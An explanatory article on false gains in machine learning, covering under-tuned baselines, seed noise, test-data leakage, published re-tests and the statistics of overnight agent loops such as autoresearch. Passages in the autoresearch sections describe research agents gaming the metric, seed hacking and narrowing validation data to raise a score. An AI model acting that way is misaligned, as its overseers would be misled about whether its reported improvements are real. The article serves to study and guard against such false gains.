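# Fair comparison and false gains in AI-run machine learning research

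## What is a fair comparison, and what does a research agent do?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples. Researchers can seldom tell from theory which of two learning methods will do better, so they train both and compare the scores. The existing method is called the baseline, and a new method gets attention mostly by beating it. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) lists 41 design choices that can lead an experiment to a false conclusion.

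Some reported improvements are false gains, which disappear when the baseline gets the same care as the new method or when someone measures both on fresh data. Human researchers have produced false gains for as long as the field has used benchmarks. AI systems now propose the changes, run the experiments and pick the winners, sometimes completing a hundred trials in a night. To judge their results, a reader first needs to know what a sound experiment looks like.

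### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants a program that names the bird in a photograph. The baseline is a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes labelled photographs in small batches, and after each batch the training code changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

Before training starts, the researcher has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how much each update changes the network (the learning rate), how many layers the network has, and how many photographs go into a batch. A badly chosen learning rate can lower accuracy by more than a good new idea raises it, so people try several values, either by hand or with an automatic search called hyperparameter optimisation (HPO). HPO does not change the method itself.

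The researcher's idea is a new kind of layer. To find out whether it helps, the researcher divides the photographs into three sets. The researcher uses the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to choose a learning rate and decide whether to include the new layer. The held-out test set is not used until all the choices have been made. The version that scores best on the validation photographs does so partly because it suits those particular photographs, so its score is a little too high. The test set avoids this bias because its photographs played no part in any choice.

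Scores also depend on chance. Training starts from random weights and goes through the photographs in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so the same method gets a different score with a different seed. The spread of scores across seeds is called the noise floor. If each method is run only once, a difference smaller than the noise floor is little evidence that one method is better.

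The amount of noise varies enormously. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one model ended with test accuracies between 9% and 99%, which is surely near the worst case. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Thomas had tried a series of changes to a small home-made language model. One improved the result by 0.3%, and the best improved it by 2%. Thomas then trained seven more models to see whether gains of that size could be luck. The random starting weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness later in training, from the same starting weights, made little difference. Anyone who reshuffles the data but keeps the starting weights will therefore underestimate the noise.

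Here is the bird experiment with invented numbers. The researcher takes the baseline's learning rate from an old paper and gets 90.0% on the validation set. For the network with the new layer, the researcher tries twenty learning rates and keeps the best, which gives 91.2%, a gain of 1.2 points. Then a colleague tries the same twenty learning rates on the baseline and runs both networks with five seeds each. The baseline scores 90.7, 91.1, 91.4, 90.9 and 91.3. The new network scores 91.2, 90.8, 91.5, 91.0 and 91.1.

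| What the researcher compares | Baseline | New layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline untuned, new layer tuned, one seed | 90.0 | 91.2 | +1.2 |
| Both tuned, first seed of each | 90.7 | 91.2 | +0.5 |
| Both tuned, baseline's worst seed against new layer's best | 90.7 | 91.5 | +0.8 |
| Both tuned, baseline's best seed against new layer's worst | 91.4 | 90.8 | −0.6 |
| Both tuned, average of five seeds | 91.1 | 91.1 | 0.0 |

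Every row reports real scores from the same two methods. The new layer has no effect that this experiment can detect, yet an author could publish any of the first three rows without making up any numbers.

### Three routes to a false gain

**An under-tuned baseline** produces the first row. According to Gundersen and colleagues, researchers often fine-tune the algorithm they favour but tune the baselines poorly, or copy an old baseline score that nobody has since tried to improve. A laboratory with a large computing budget can widen the gap by using it to tune whichever method it likes. Weak baselines also spread when researchers reuse another paper's experimental design without questioning it. The error is hard to spot because the new method's own score is correct, and only the difference between it and the baseline is wrong.

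A fair comparison gives each method the same data, compute, tuning effort and number of runs. People skip equal tuning effort most often, and it is hard to define because twenty tries cover the possible settings of two hyperparameters more thoroughly than those of ten.

**Selection on noise** produces the +0.8 in the third row. Even an honest researcher who tries many changes, runs each one once and keeps whatever scores highest will keep lucky runs along with good ideas, because a single score is not enough to tell them apart.

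**Contact with the test data** is the remaining way to get a false gain. Suppose both bird networks average 90.5% on the test set. A researcher designs forty variants of the new layer, checks each against the test photographs and publishes the best, which scores 91.3%. On a new batch of photographs, that variant scores 90.5%. The gain was false because the researcher used the test set to choose the variant, even though they never trained on it.

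Validation data also become less reliable with repeated use. This is expected, and the test set is there to reveal it. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of how research agents search, measures this effect by taking the version with the best validation score and computing $\hat{p}_{val} - \hat{p}_{test}$, its improvement over the baseline on validation data minus its improvement on test data, both on a normalised scale. A positive result suggests that the version has overfitted to the validation feedback, although a difference in difficulty between the two sets can also affect the figure. Once the test data have influenced which version is chosen, this check stops working, and only fresh data will reveal the problem.

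### What research agents automate

A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes, runs experiments and decides what to try next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, includes a system if it, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. The systems it covers run on large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and can write code as well as prose.

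Automatic experimentation predates LLM agents. Since the early 2010s, researchers in the field called AutoML have built programs that search for good learning algorithms and settings. A person defines the set of options in advance, and the program searches for the best one. An LLM agent can rewrite the code itself, so its options have no clear limit.

The simplest research agents only hill-climb: they change a method again and again and keep the changes that raise a score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives this task a formal definition,

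$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathcal{M}_0, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}_{dev}, \mathcal{E}_{test}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_0$ is the starting material, typically a body of code with its data, which the agent may alter. $\mathcal{O}$ is the objective. The evaluator $\mathcal{E}_{dev}$ returns scores that the agent may consult freely, so it plays the part of the validation set, and $\mathcal{E}_{test}$ measures the same objective on held-out data. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates that the agent produces, and $S_{test}$ the score from the held-out evaluator, the aim is to find

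$$\mathcal{M}^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathcal{M}' \in \mathcal{A}} S_{test}(\mathcal{M}'),$$

without using the test evaluator to guide the search. A candidate that exploits some quirk of the development data and gains nothing on the test data does not count as a solution. Read as a goal, the formula is fine. As a procedure it would defeat itself, because anyone who scored hundreds of candidates on the test data and kept the highest would have turned the test set into a second validation set.

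The most ambitious systems pick a problem, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and draft a paper, which an automated reviewer or a workshop then judges. Each added stage brings choices that a hill-climbing agent never faces, such as which baselines to include and which runs to report. Ding and colleagues warn that such a manuscript may rest on a weak baseline or on a result that the system picked out afterwards from many attempts, which are the first two routes above.

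### The loop in autoresearch

The best-known hill-climbing system is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In this system, a coding agent works overnight without supervision to improve a small language model.

Three files matter. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and evaluation code, and the agent may not change it. `train.py` holds the model, the training procedure and all the hyperparameters in about 630 lines, where, in Karpathy's words, "everything is fair game" for the agent. `program.md` is a page of plain-English instructions to the agent and the only file the human edits during the work.

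In each cycle, the agent reads the current `train.py` and the results so far, then writes a change. The script trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor. The evaluation code then returns a single number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of the validation text. Lower is better, because a model that predicts text well needs fewer bits. Counting per byte keeps models comparable even if they split text into different units. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

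The changes are mostly small. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the chart of an early run in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. It halved the amount of text in each batch, which fits more updates into the five minutes. It also lengthened the final phase in which the learning rate falls and added a ninth layer. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) records edits from a similar set-up. In one cycle, an agent raised one setting of the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) from 0.95 to 0.97, and in another it swapped one standard normalisation layer for another.

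Much of this looks like hyperparameter tuning, and critics immediately said so. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that some of them argued Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy answered that older automatic searches over network designs were "totally useless by comparison" with an LLM that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Both sides could cite the same log of kept changes, so settling the dispute requires giving a conventional search the same starting point and computing time as the agent. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, made this possible by automatically extracting 14 hyperparameters from `train.py`, including the number of layers, the batch size and four separate learning rates, so that an ordinary HPO program could search over them.

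The pattern has spread because it has few requirements. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) lists them as a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and applies the pattern to a program that aligns noisy transcripts of Quran recitation with the written text. The agent does not have to train a model.

### What the loop leaves out

The loop gets several things right when measured against the bird experiment. Every candidate trains on the same data for the same five minutes and is scored by the same code, which the agent can't change. But the comparison people quote from such a run, the last score against the first, is uneven because the starting configuration has had only whatever tuning its human author gave it, while the final one was selected from a hundred further tries. This matters a great deal for the claim that the agent has discovered a better method, though it hardly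 matters to someone who only wants a better model by morning, provided the gain is real.

A careful human researcher who saw a small improvement would rerun the experiment with other seeds before believing it. The basic loop trains each candidate once and keeps any improvement, however slight. Human competitions are stricter. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where people race to train a small language model efficiently, a result must clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking", as the AI company Prime Intellect explains in an account of agents attempting it. In autoresearch, the agent can edit the file that contains the seed. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) treats it as known that loops with a single score can raise it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. Autoresearch blocks only the second method.

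There is also no held-out test set, so all hundred decisions made in a night are based on the same validation text. This design choice is easy to change. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents have twelve hours and eight processors to improve on a published method whose results have already been reproduced. The test data are not on the agents' machine, and a human operator runs the final evaluation after the search has ended.

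The loop also doesn't test explanations for why an edit helps. In the version that Ferreira and colleagues ran, the agent had to supply one line with each edit, saying what it had changed and why. The loop then kept or discarded the edit based on its score, and nothing checked the reason. If a smaller batch helps, the loop moves on to the next edit. A human researcher would want to know whether the smaller batch helps in general or only because training stops after five minutes, and would design another experiment to find out.

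In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha argues that agents still lack the domain knowledge needed to decide what to optimise and to notice when an agent is gaming the metric instead of solving the problem. In autoresearch, Karpathy chose the metric before the agent started, and whoever reads the log in the morning has to notice any gaming.

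## How often have claimed gains in machine learning vanished on re-testing?

Since 2017, several teams have re-run published machine learning methods against baselines they had carefully tuned. Most of the gains they checked shrank or disappeared. One gain in twelve held up in recommender systems, and one in eight held up in image classification from small data sets. These figures are easy to misuse because each team re-tested a different kind of claim and judged it by a different standard.

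### Old methods with proper tuning

In 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The usual baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that several newer ones had beaten. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tested two of the newer designs: the human-designed recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

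Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights and the same automatic tuner, which ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. They scored the results by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the best earlier LSTM of similar size had scored 69.0, against 65.4 for the RHN and 64.0 for NAS. After equal tuning, the LSTM moved from last place to first, scoring 58.3 against 59.7 for NAS and 62.2 for the RHN.

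The noise was too small to explain this. Retraining with new seeds moved the scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM also won on a second text collection, by a wider margin. On a third, it only tied with the RHN. Neither matched the best published RHN score there, but that score came from a model trained for about ten times as long, so the re-test does not refute it.

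The LSTM had improved by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly during development. Uneven tuning is hard to avoid, because anyone who spends months on a new method will adjust its settings many times and will probably run the baseline once or twice near the end.

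Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don't Use It*, found the same pattern in image classification with few labelled examples. They tuned a plain network and eight specialised methods published between 2017 and 2021 separately on each of six data sets, with at least 100 trials each time, then trained each final version ten times. The plain network averaged 67.9% and beat every specialised method except harmonic networks, which build in preset filters of a kind used in image compression and averaged 68.7%.

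Brigato and colleagues also went back to the original papers to see what had gone wrong. Three of those papers had trained the same plain network on similar data and reported accuracies of 46.5%, 52.2% and 26.4%. When Brigato and colleagues tuned that network, it reached 58.2% on the kind of data used in the first two papers and 45.0% on the kind used in the third. The new methods scored within about five points of their published results, and one did better than originally reported. So the papers had reported the accuracy of their own methods more or less correctly but had understated the baseline by about 6 to 19 points. The comparison is rough, because each paper drew its own random sample of photographs, but an error of that size would be large enough to account for most published gains.

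Even harmonic networks, the method that held up on re-testing, lost much of their lead. Their published margin on one kind of data was about six points, but on a slightly harder version of the same data, the tuned plain network beat them by 1.7 points. They won overall because of their results on four of the other five data sets.

### Many variants, no clear winner

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, which differed mainly in the formula that scores errors during training. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them in *Are GANs Created Equal?* They gave each variant essentially the same network design and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of four image collections. For each variant and collection,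 they then retrained the best setting 50 times with new random seeds.

"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the two versions in the original GAN paper. It also found that a supposedly bad variant with a large tuning budget could beat a good one with a small budget. A published ranking of GANs might therefore largely reflect how much computing went into tuning each one.

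Their detailed scores are less bleak than that conclusion. The scores measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. On photographs of celebrities' faces, a variant called WGAN-GP averaged 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0, a gap many times larger than the spread between seeds. On handwritten digits, WGAN-GP scored 20.3 and the non-saturating GAN 6.8. A related variant, WGAN, averaged better than the non-saturating GAN on all four image collections, though by only 0.1 on the digits. A large gain therefore survived for anyone who wanted to generate faces, but little did for anyone who wanted an improvement on every kind of image.

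### Seeds and code in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and the results are exceptionally noisy. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016).

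One split of ten runs shows that this can happen, but not how often. Still, five seeds was a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson and colleagues used five or fewer themselves, as did every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed. Some researchers also reported only the best few of the trials they ran.

The choice of code also mattered. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on the running task with the same hyperparameters. The average reward was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with a second version and 205 with a third. A researcher could get a ninefold difference in the baseline just by downloading a different version of it. A research agent that writes its own copy of a baseline and gets it slightly wrong can distort a comparison in the same way.

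Henderson and colleagues did not count how many published claims failed. Later researchers examined individual claims, and *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes two cases. Tucker and colleagues traced the gains credited to one new technique to details of its implementation. Engstrom and colleagues compared TRPO with its popular successor, PPO, and concluded that small improvements in PPO's code caused most of the difference. PPO's users did get better results, but the explanation for those results failed, which matters to anyone who wants to use the idea in another program.

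### Recommender systems

The most systematic re-test concerns recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products based on people's past choices. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers proposing neural networks for this task at four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018. When code or data were missing, they wrote to the papers' authors and waited 30 days for a reply. They could re-run seven of the 18.

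They compared these seven neural networks with very simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked or recommending the most popular items to everybody. They tuned most of the simple methods with 35 trials each and used the networks' published settings. Six of the seven networks often did worse than the simple methods. A network for recommending products had beaten every baseline in its own paper, but that paper had left out the most-popular-items method, which easily beat the network on one of its three data sets.

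Some of the papers also contained plain mistakes. The code for two of them used the test data to decide when to stop training. A third paper, on a method called SpectralCF, came with a division of the data into training and test sets, and on that division SpectralCF beat the best simple method by 50%. But the test set contained far more popular items than a random division would give. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random divisions, following the paper's description, SpectralCF lost to every simple method they tried. They asked the authors about the discrepancy and received no explanation.

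One of the six, neural collaborative filtering, had since become a standard baseline. Simple methods beat it on one of its two data sets. It clearly beat them on the other, but lost to a linear model from 2011. Later authors who compared their networks only with this one could report progress without testing against a strong method.

The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then tuned the 2011 linear model and compared it with Mult-VAE on film ratings from Netflix. Mult-VAE still found more of the relevant films, but its lead was much smaller. Its top 50 included 41.4% of them, against 40.0% for the linear model. The difference was negligible on a measure that also rewards putting the best films first.

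In a follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) widened the search to six conference series. They found 26 papers and could re-run 12. Simple methods beat eight of the networks. When the team added older linear models to the baselines, only one of the 12 was still clearly better, and only on one data set.

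In one respect these re-tests reversed the usual unfairness, because the team tuned the baselines afresh but ran almost all the neural networks with their original settings. This was reasonable, since the networks' inventors had chosen those settings for the same data. More tuning might have changed the result for a network that lost narrowly, but very probably not for one that lost to a list of bestsellers.

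### Transformers and optimisers

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, but few have been widely adopted. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference, and most of those that helped were either minor or had been developed in that same codebase. The team suspected that many gains depend on implementation details and disappear when the change is moved to another codebase.

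Every variant in that study used the same training recipe. This removes the advantage a new method gets from extra tuning, but it may also penalise a change that needs, say, a lower learning rate. Melis and colleagues had tested how good each design could get, while this study tested whether a change helps someone who adds it to an existing program and leaves the settings alone, so an idea could pass either test and fail the other.

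The result has held up at a larger scale. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests a newer set of changes on models with 1.2 billion weights, more than five times as many as in the earlier study. It adds repeated seeds to establish a noise floor, and scores on practical tasks because perplexity has proved unreliable for predicting them.

Optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, have a similar history. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a list of well over a hundred methods, each with a paper claiming significant benefits. Most practitioners have never used any of them. Dahl and colleagues see a conflict of interest, because the main evidence for a new optimiser usually comes from its inventors, who also control the baselines.

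They built a public competition with fixed hardware and explicit rules for tuning, then entered eight well-known optimisers themselves. This time they found real differences. One optimiser, NadamW, did well on every standard task. NadamW and its close relative AdamW scored above two older methods, largely because they had trouble finding good ranges of settings for the older ones. Ease of tuning is an advantage in practice, but an experiment that gave every optimiser unlimited trials would not show it.

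### Recent cases

Newer fields have repeated the old mistake of understating how well existing methods perform. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two examples. One is a review by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 76 papers that claimed to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and fluid flow, faster with machine learning than with ordinary numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the numerical methods perform.

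The other example concerns reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in large language models. Chandak and colleagues (2025) examined seven papers that reported higher benchmark scores after such training. The researchers did not see the improvements, because the papers' scores for the untrained models were well below those already published elsewhere.

A language model's test score depends on choices that work like hyperparameters, even though testing involves no learning rate to adjust. Stoltz and colleagues mention the wording of the prompt, the limit on text length, and the code that extracts the final answer. Suppose that code recognises an answer only if it is in a box, and the original model often omits the box. Training the model to box its answers would then raise its score without making it better at mathematics.

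*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) examines tuning in offline policy learning, in which a program learns to control a robot or play a game from recorded examples. The researchers trained 162,864 programs with ten algorithms on 114 data sets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. They aimed for 200 hyperparameter settings for each combination of algorithm and data set, which let them check what someone with a smaller budget would have concluded.

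On robotics and similar control tasks, 25 to 50 tuning trials gave most of the available improvement in an algorithm's score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize. A researcher can therefore tune every method to a respectable score and still rank them in the wrong order. On the 49 data sets where Omi and colleagues could compare them, an algorithm called BCQ ranked above one called IQL before tuning and below it afterwards.

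Hyperparameters also caused more variation than seeds in 92% of the combinations. Running more seeds, the usual advice for making a comparison trustworthy, does not fix a baseline with a bad learning rate. The two sources of variation became similar in size only among the best quarter of settings, so seeds matter most after tuning.

The choice of data sets could change the winner too. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 control data sets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 25% of the subsets of ten data sets and 15% of the subsets of 20. By searching through the subsets, they could put any of three algorithms first. Influential papers in the field have used about a dozen data sets, so an author could pick a favourable dozen without attracting notice.

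Simple baselines did well here too. The best method on Atari games was a version of behaviour cloning that discards the worse recorded examples and just imitates the rest. On the control tasks, however, a newer and more elaborate method called ACT came first overall, even though every rival had been through the same search.

### Why the counts do not give a base rate

A base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. One for machine learning would be useful as a starting point for calculating the chance that a newly announced gain is real. The available counts are given below.

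| Re-test | What the team examined | Treatment of the baseline | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | 2 newer recurrent networks | Same automatic tuning for all | Neither beat the LSTM; one tie on 1 of 3 data sets |
| Lucic and colleagues | 7 GAN variants | 100 settings each, then 50 reruns | No consistent winner; large gains on faces |
| Henderson and colleagues | 4 reinforcement learning algorithms | Varied seeds, settings and code | No count of claims |
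| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, larger study | 12 of 26 recommender papers | Fresh tuning, 50 trials per method | 1 of 12, on one data set |
| Brigato and colleagues | 8 methods for small image sets | At least 100 trials for every method | 1 of 8 |
| Narang and colleagues | More than 40 Transformer changes | Shared code and training recipe | A minority, mostly minor or from the same code |
| McGreivy and Hakim, as told by Stoltz and colleagues | 76 papers on differential equations | Review of the published baselines | 16 of 76 had no understated baseline |
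| Chandak and colleagues, as told by Stoltz and colleagues | 7 papers on training models to reason | Comparison with earlier published scores | None mentioned |

The rows that have numbers can't be combined into a reliable overall rate. One of 12, one of 8 and 16 of 76 add up to 18 of 96, or 19%, but most of that total comes from the differential equations, where the 16 are papers without a particular fault. Nobody showed that the gains in those papers were real or that the other 60 gains were false, since a method that beats a weak baseline can also beat a strong one.

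Even within a single study, the number of claimed gains that vanish depends on what counts as failure. Simple methods beat eight of the 12 recommender networks, leaving four unbeaten. When the baselines included linear models, only one of the same 12 networks was unbeaten on the same data. In the GAN study, either no variants or several could count as improvements, depending on whether a variant has to win on all the image collections or only one.

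Gundersen and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a result can be reproducible. A second team may get identical outputs, get different outputs that lead to the same conclusion under the original analysis, or reach that conclusion through a different analysis. Many of the recommender papers came close to meeting the first standard, since their code ran and gave roughly the published numbers. They failed the third because the researchers had compared their methods with the wrong baselines, which made the claims of progress wrong.

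The choice of which fields to re-test pushes the failure rate up. Re-testing can take a lot of computation (the GAN experiments alone took almost seven years of processor time), so people do it where they already suspect a problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues started from reports of illusory progress in neighbouring fields, and Brigato and colleagues had noticed that authors were comparing new methods with untuned baselines. People rarely re-test overwhelming gains. Dahl and colleagues recall that neural networks won over computer vision researchers by succeeding in high-profile competitions. The counts above don't include that gain, which was among the largest in the field's history.

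Selection within each field can also skew the results. The recommender team took every relevant paper from the conferences it searched instead of hand-picking them, which makes its count the most trustworthy in the table. But it could not re-run 14 of the 26 papers, so the survival rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none of those 14 gains were real, to 58%, if all of them were. The true rate is probably nearer 4%, because authors who share working code are unlikely to be more careless than those who don't, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

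Finally, the people running a re-test also have to tune the methods they test. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), Anand, Wang and colleagues asked 31 people to tune the same network for the same task, with the same hardware and seeds and a two-hour limit. More experienced people got better results, but even among those with over nine months of experience, final accuracy could differ by 5%, which is more than many published gains. When a method fails a re-test, its inventor can always reply that the testers didn't know how to use it, and this will sometimes be true.

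The record does support the narrower judgement that a modest gain over a baseline the inventors tuned themselves, in a field where nobody has checked the baselines, is more likely than not to shrink a lot under fair comparison. It is harder to say what this implies for a research agent, because the counts from human research cover finished papers that authors chose to write up and referees accepted. An agent's log contains every small edit that happened to lower a score overnight, including weak ones that no one has yet filtered out.

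## How does a search report gains when no idea works?

An agent that tries a hundred edits in a night will log several improvements even if none of the edits does anything. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) took a version of autoresearch adapted for Apple computers and renamed one variable in the training script from `t_start` to `t_begin`, which leaves the computation unchanged. They ran the renamed script 20 times and compared each run with a fresh run of the original. The renamed script scored better in 8 of the 20 comparisons, so a loop that keeps anything with a better score would have recorded eight gains.

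The number and apparent size of the lucky gains a search records depend on how many edits the agent tries, how it decides which to keep, how many of its ideas work, and how often it reuses the same validation data.

### The best of many useless edits

Suppose an agent tries $N$ edits, none of which has any effect, and the scores vary by chance with standard deviation $s$. Any single edit is as likely to score below the baseline as above it. But the agent reports the highest score, and the highest of many random draws usually lies well above the average. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the winner beats the baseline on average by

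$$s\,\kappa_N,$$

where $\kappa_N$ is the average size of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten edits $\kappa_N$ is about 1.5, and for a hundred it is about 2.5. The second figure is easy to check roughly: about one normal draw in 160 lands 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a hundred draws have a fair chance of including one.

| Useless edits tried | Average lead of the best score over the baseline | Average number of recorded "improvements" |
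|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 s | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 s | 4.2 |
| 700 | 3.1 s | 6.1 |

The last column is for the keep-if-better rule, explained below. The lead due to luck grows slowly as the search gets longer. Going from 100 edits to 700 adds only 0.6 s, while halving the noise would halve the lead.

The formula optimistically assumes that every edit is equally noisy. Zanolini and Le measured eight versions of their training recipe and found standard deviations from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte, a tenfold range. Noisier versions are more likely to produce the best score. If 90 useless edits have noise $s$ and ten have noise $3s$, the best of the 90 will appear to gain about $2.5s$ and the best of the ten about $4.6s$, so the reported winner will usually be an edit that made training less stable.

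Real searches also contain some edits that matter. Let the true effects of the edits vary with standard deviation $t$. On average, the share of the winner's apparent advantage over the other edits that is real is then

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}.$$

Half of the advantage is real if the true effects have the same standard deviation as the noise, but only a tenth is real if their standard deviation is a third as large.

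Hu and Tang (2026) tested a fuller version of this formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for solving school maths problems and for sorting questions and bank customers' queries by topic. Each round produced four rewrites, which they scored on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop used 16 questions to pick the best rewrite, the winner's real advantage over its rivals was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The formula's predictions of this share were off by about six percentage points on average, and by about half that without the assumption that the true effects are normally distributed.

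### How many useless edits does a loop keep?

Because autoresearch compares each edit with the stored best score, the number of useless edits it can be expected to keep doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Count the baseline as the first score. When the $k$-th score arrives, each of the $k$ scores is equally likely to be the best, so the newest one sets a record with probability $1/k$. Adding up these probabilities for $N$ edits gives

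$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{N+1}=H_{N+1}-1,$$

where $H_{N+1}$ is the harmonic number, the sum of $1/k$ for $k$ from 1 to $N+1$. A hundred useless edits therefore give about four recorded improvements, and 700 give about six.

The first ten edits produce two records on average, and the next ninety produce about two more. A chart of such a run shows quick progress followed by a long plateau, as does a chart of a search that makes real gains and then runs out of good ideas.

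A loop that retrains the current best version for every comparison, as Zanolini and Le did, will keep about half of all useless edits. Comparing against a stored best score lets far fewer through, because that score is already a lucky one. Only one of Zanolini and Le's 20 renamed runs beat the best of five earlier baseline runs. The disadvantage is that a real improvement also has to beat the lucky score.

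The record count gives a quick test of whether any edit in a published log worked. In the early autoresearch run that Tan charted, the agent kept 15 of 83 edits, which suggests that at least one of them worked. If all 83 had been useless, the agent would have kept about four, and the chance of keeping 15 or more would have been below one in 10,000.

Most of the 15 kept edits could still be useless. After a large real improvement, the loop stores one new score, and the useless edits that follow get a fresh chance to beat it. Suppose three of the 83 edits gave large real gains, evenly spaced through the run, and the other 80 did nothing. The gains would divide the run into four stretches of 20 useless edits, each producing about 2.6 lucky records. The agent would keep about 14 edits, only three of which helped. With four real gains, it would keep about 16. So eleven or twelve of the kept edits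 in the chart could be useless, although this is close to the worst case, because many failed edits do harm and harmful edits seldom set records.

When most edits do harm, a search can report no gains at all. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) restarted plain autoresearch from a configuration that their team of agents had already tuned, and it kept none of its next 100 edits. If those edits had been neutral and the starting score ordinary, the chance of no records would have been 1 in 101. A lucky starting score would make the result less surprising. If it had been the best of 100 equivalent runs, the chance would have been one in two. But the agents had retested narrow gains on a second seed, which limits that kind of luck, so the likelier explanation is that most edits to a well-tuned program make it worse.

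### How many of the kept edits are real?

The share of reported findings that are true depends heavily on how many good ideas there were to begin with. John Ioannidis (2005) made this argument about medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, and the same arithmetic applies to machine learning.

Take 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. The researcher tests each one with an experiment that detects a working idea 80% of the time (its power) and passes a useless idea 5% of the time (its error rate). The experiment finds 80 of the 100 good ideas and also passes 45 of the 900 useless ones. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are true, or 64%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of good ideas, $P$ the power and $\alpha$ the error rate,

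$$\text{share true}=\frac{\pi P}{\pi P+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If the researcher instead tries each idea 20 times, perhaps with different seeds, learning rates or data sets, and reports it if any try succeeds, many more useless ideas get reported. A useless idea fails all 20 independent tries with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so 64% of the useless ideas succeed at least once, which produces 577 false findings. Nearly all of the 100 good ideas succeed too, so the share of true findings falls to 100 out of 677, or 15%.

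Economists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Shin (2026), a Philadelphia Fed economist who adapted an agent loop to economic forecasting, argues that coding agents increase them by making the search fast and easy. A human would need a week to try 20 versions of a weak idea, and boredom would limit the search, but an agent can try them all in a morning.

If a plain keep-if-better loop compares one run of the edit with one fresh run of the baseline, it accepts a useless edit half the time, rather than 5% of the time. The table shows the share of findings that are true under each procedure, assuming 80% power for a single try.

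| Share of ideas that work | One try, 5% error rate | Best of 20 tries, 5% error rate | One run each, keep if better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 64% | 15% | 15% |
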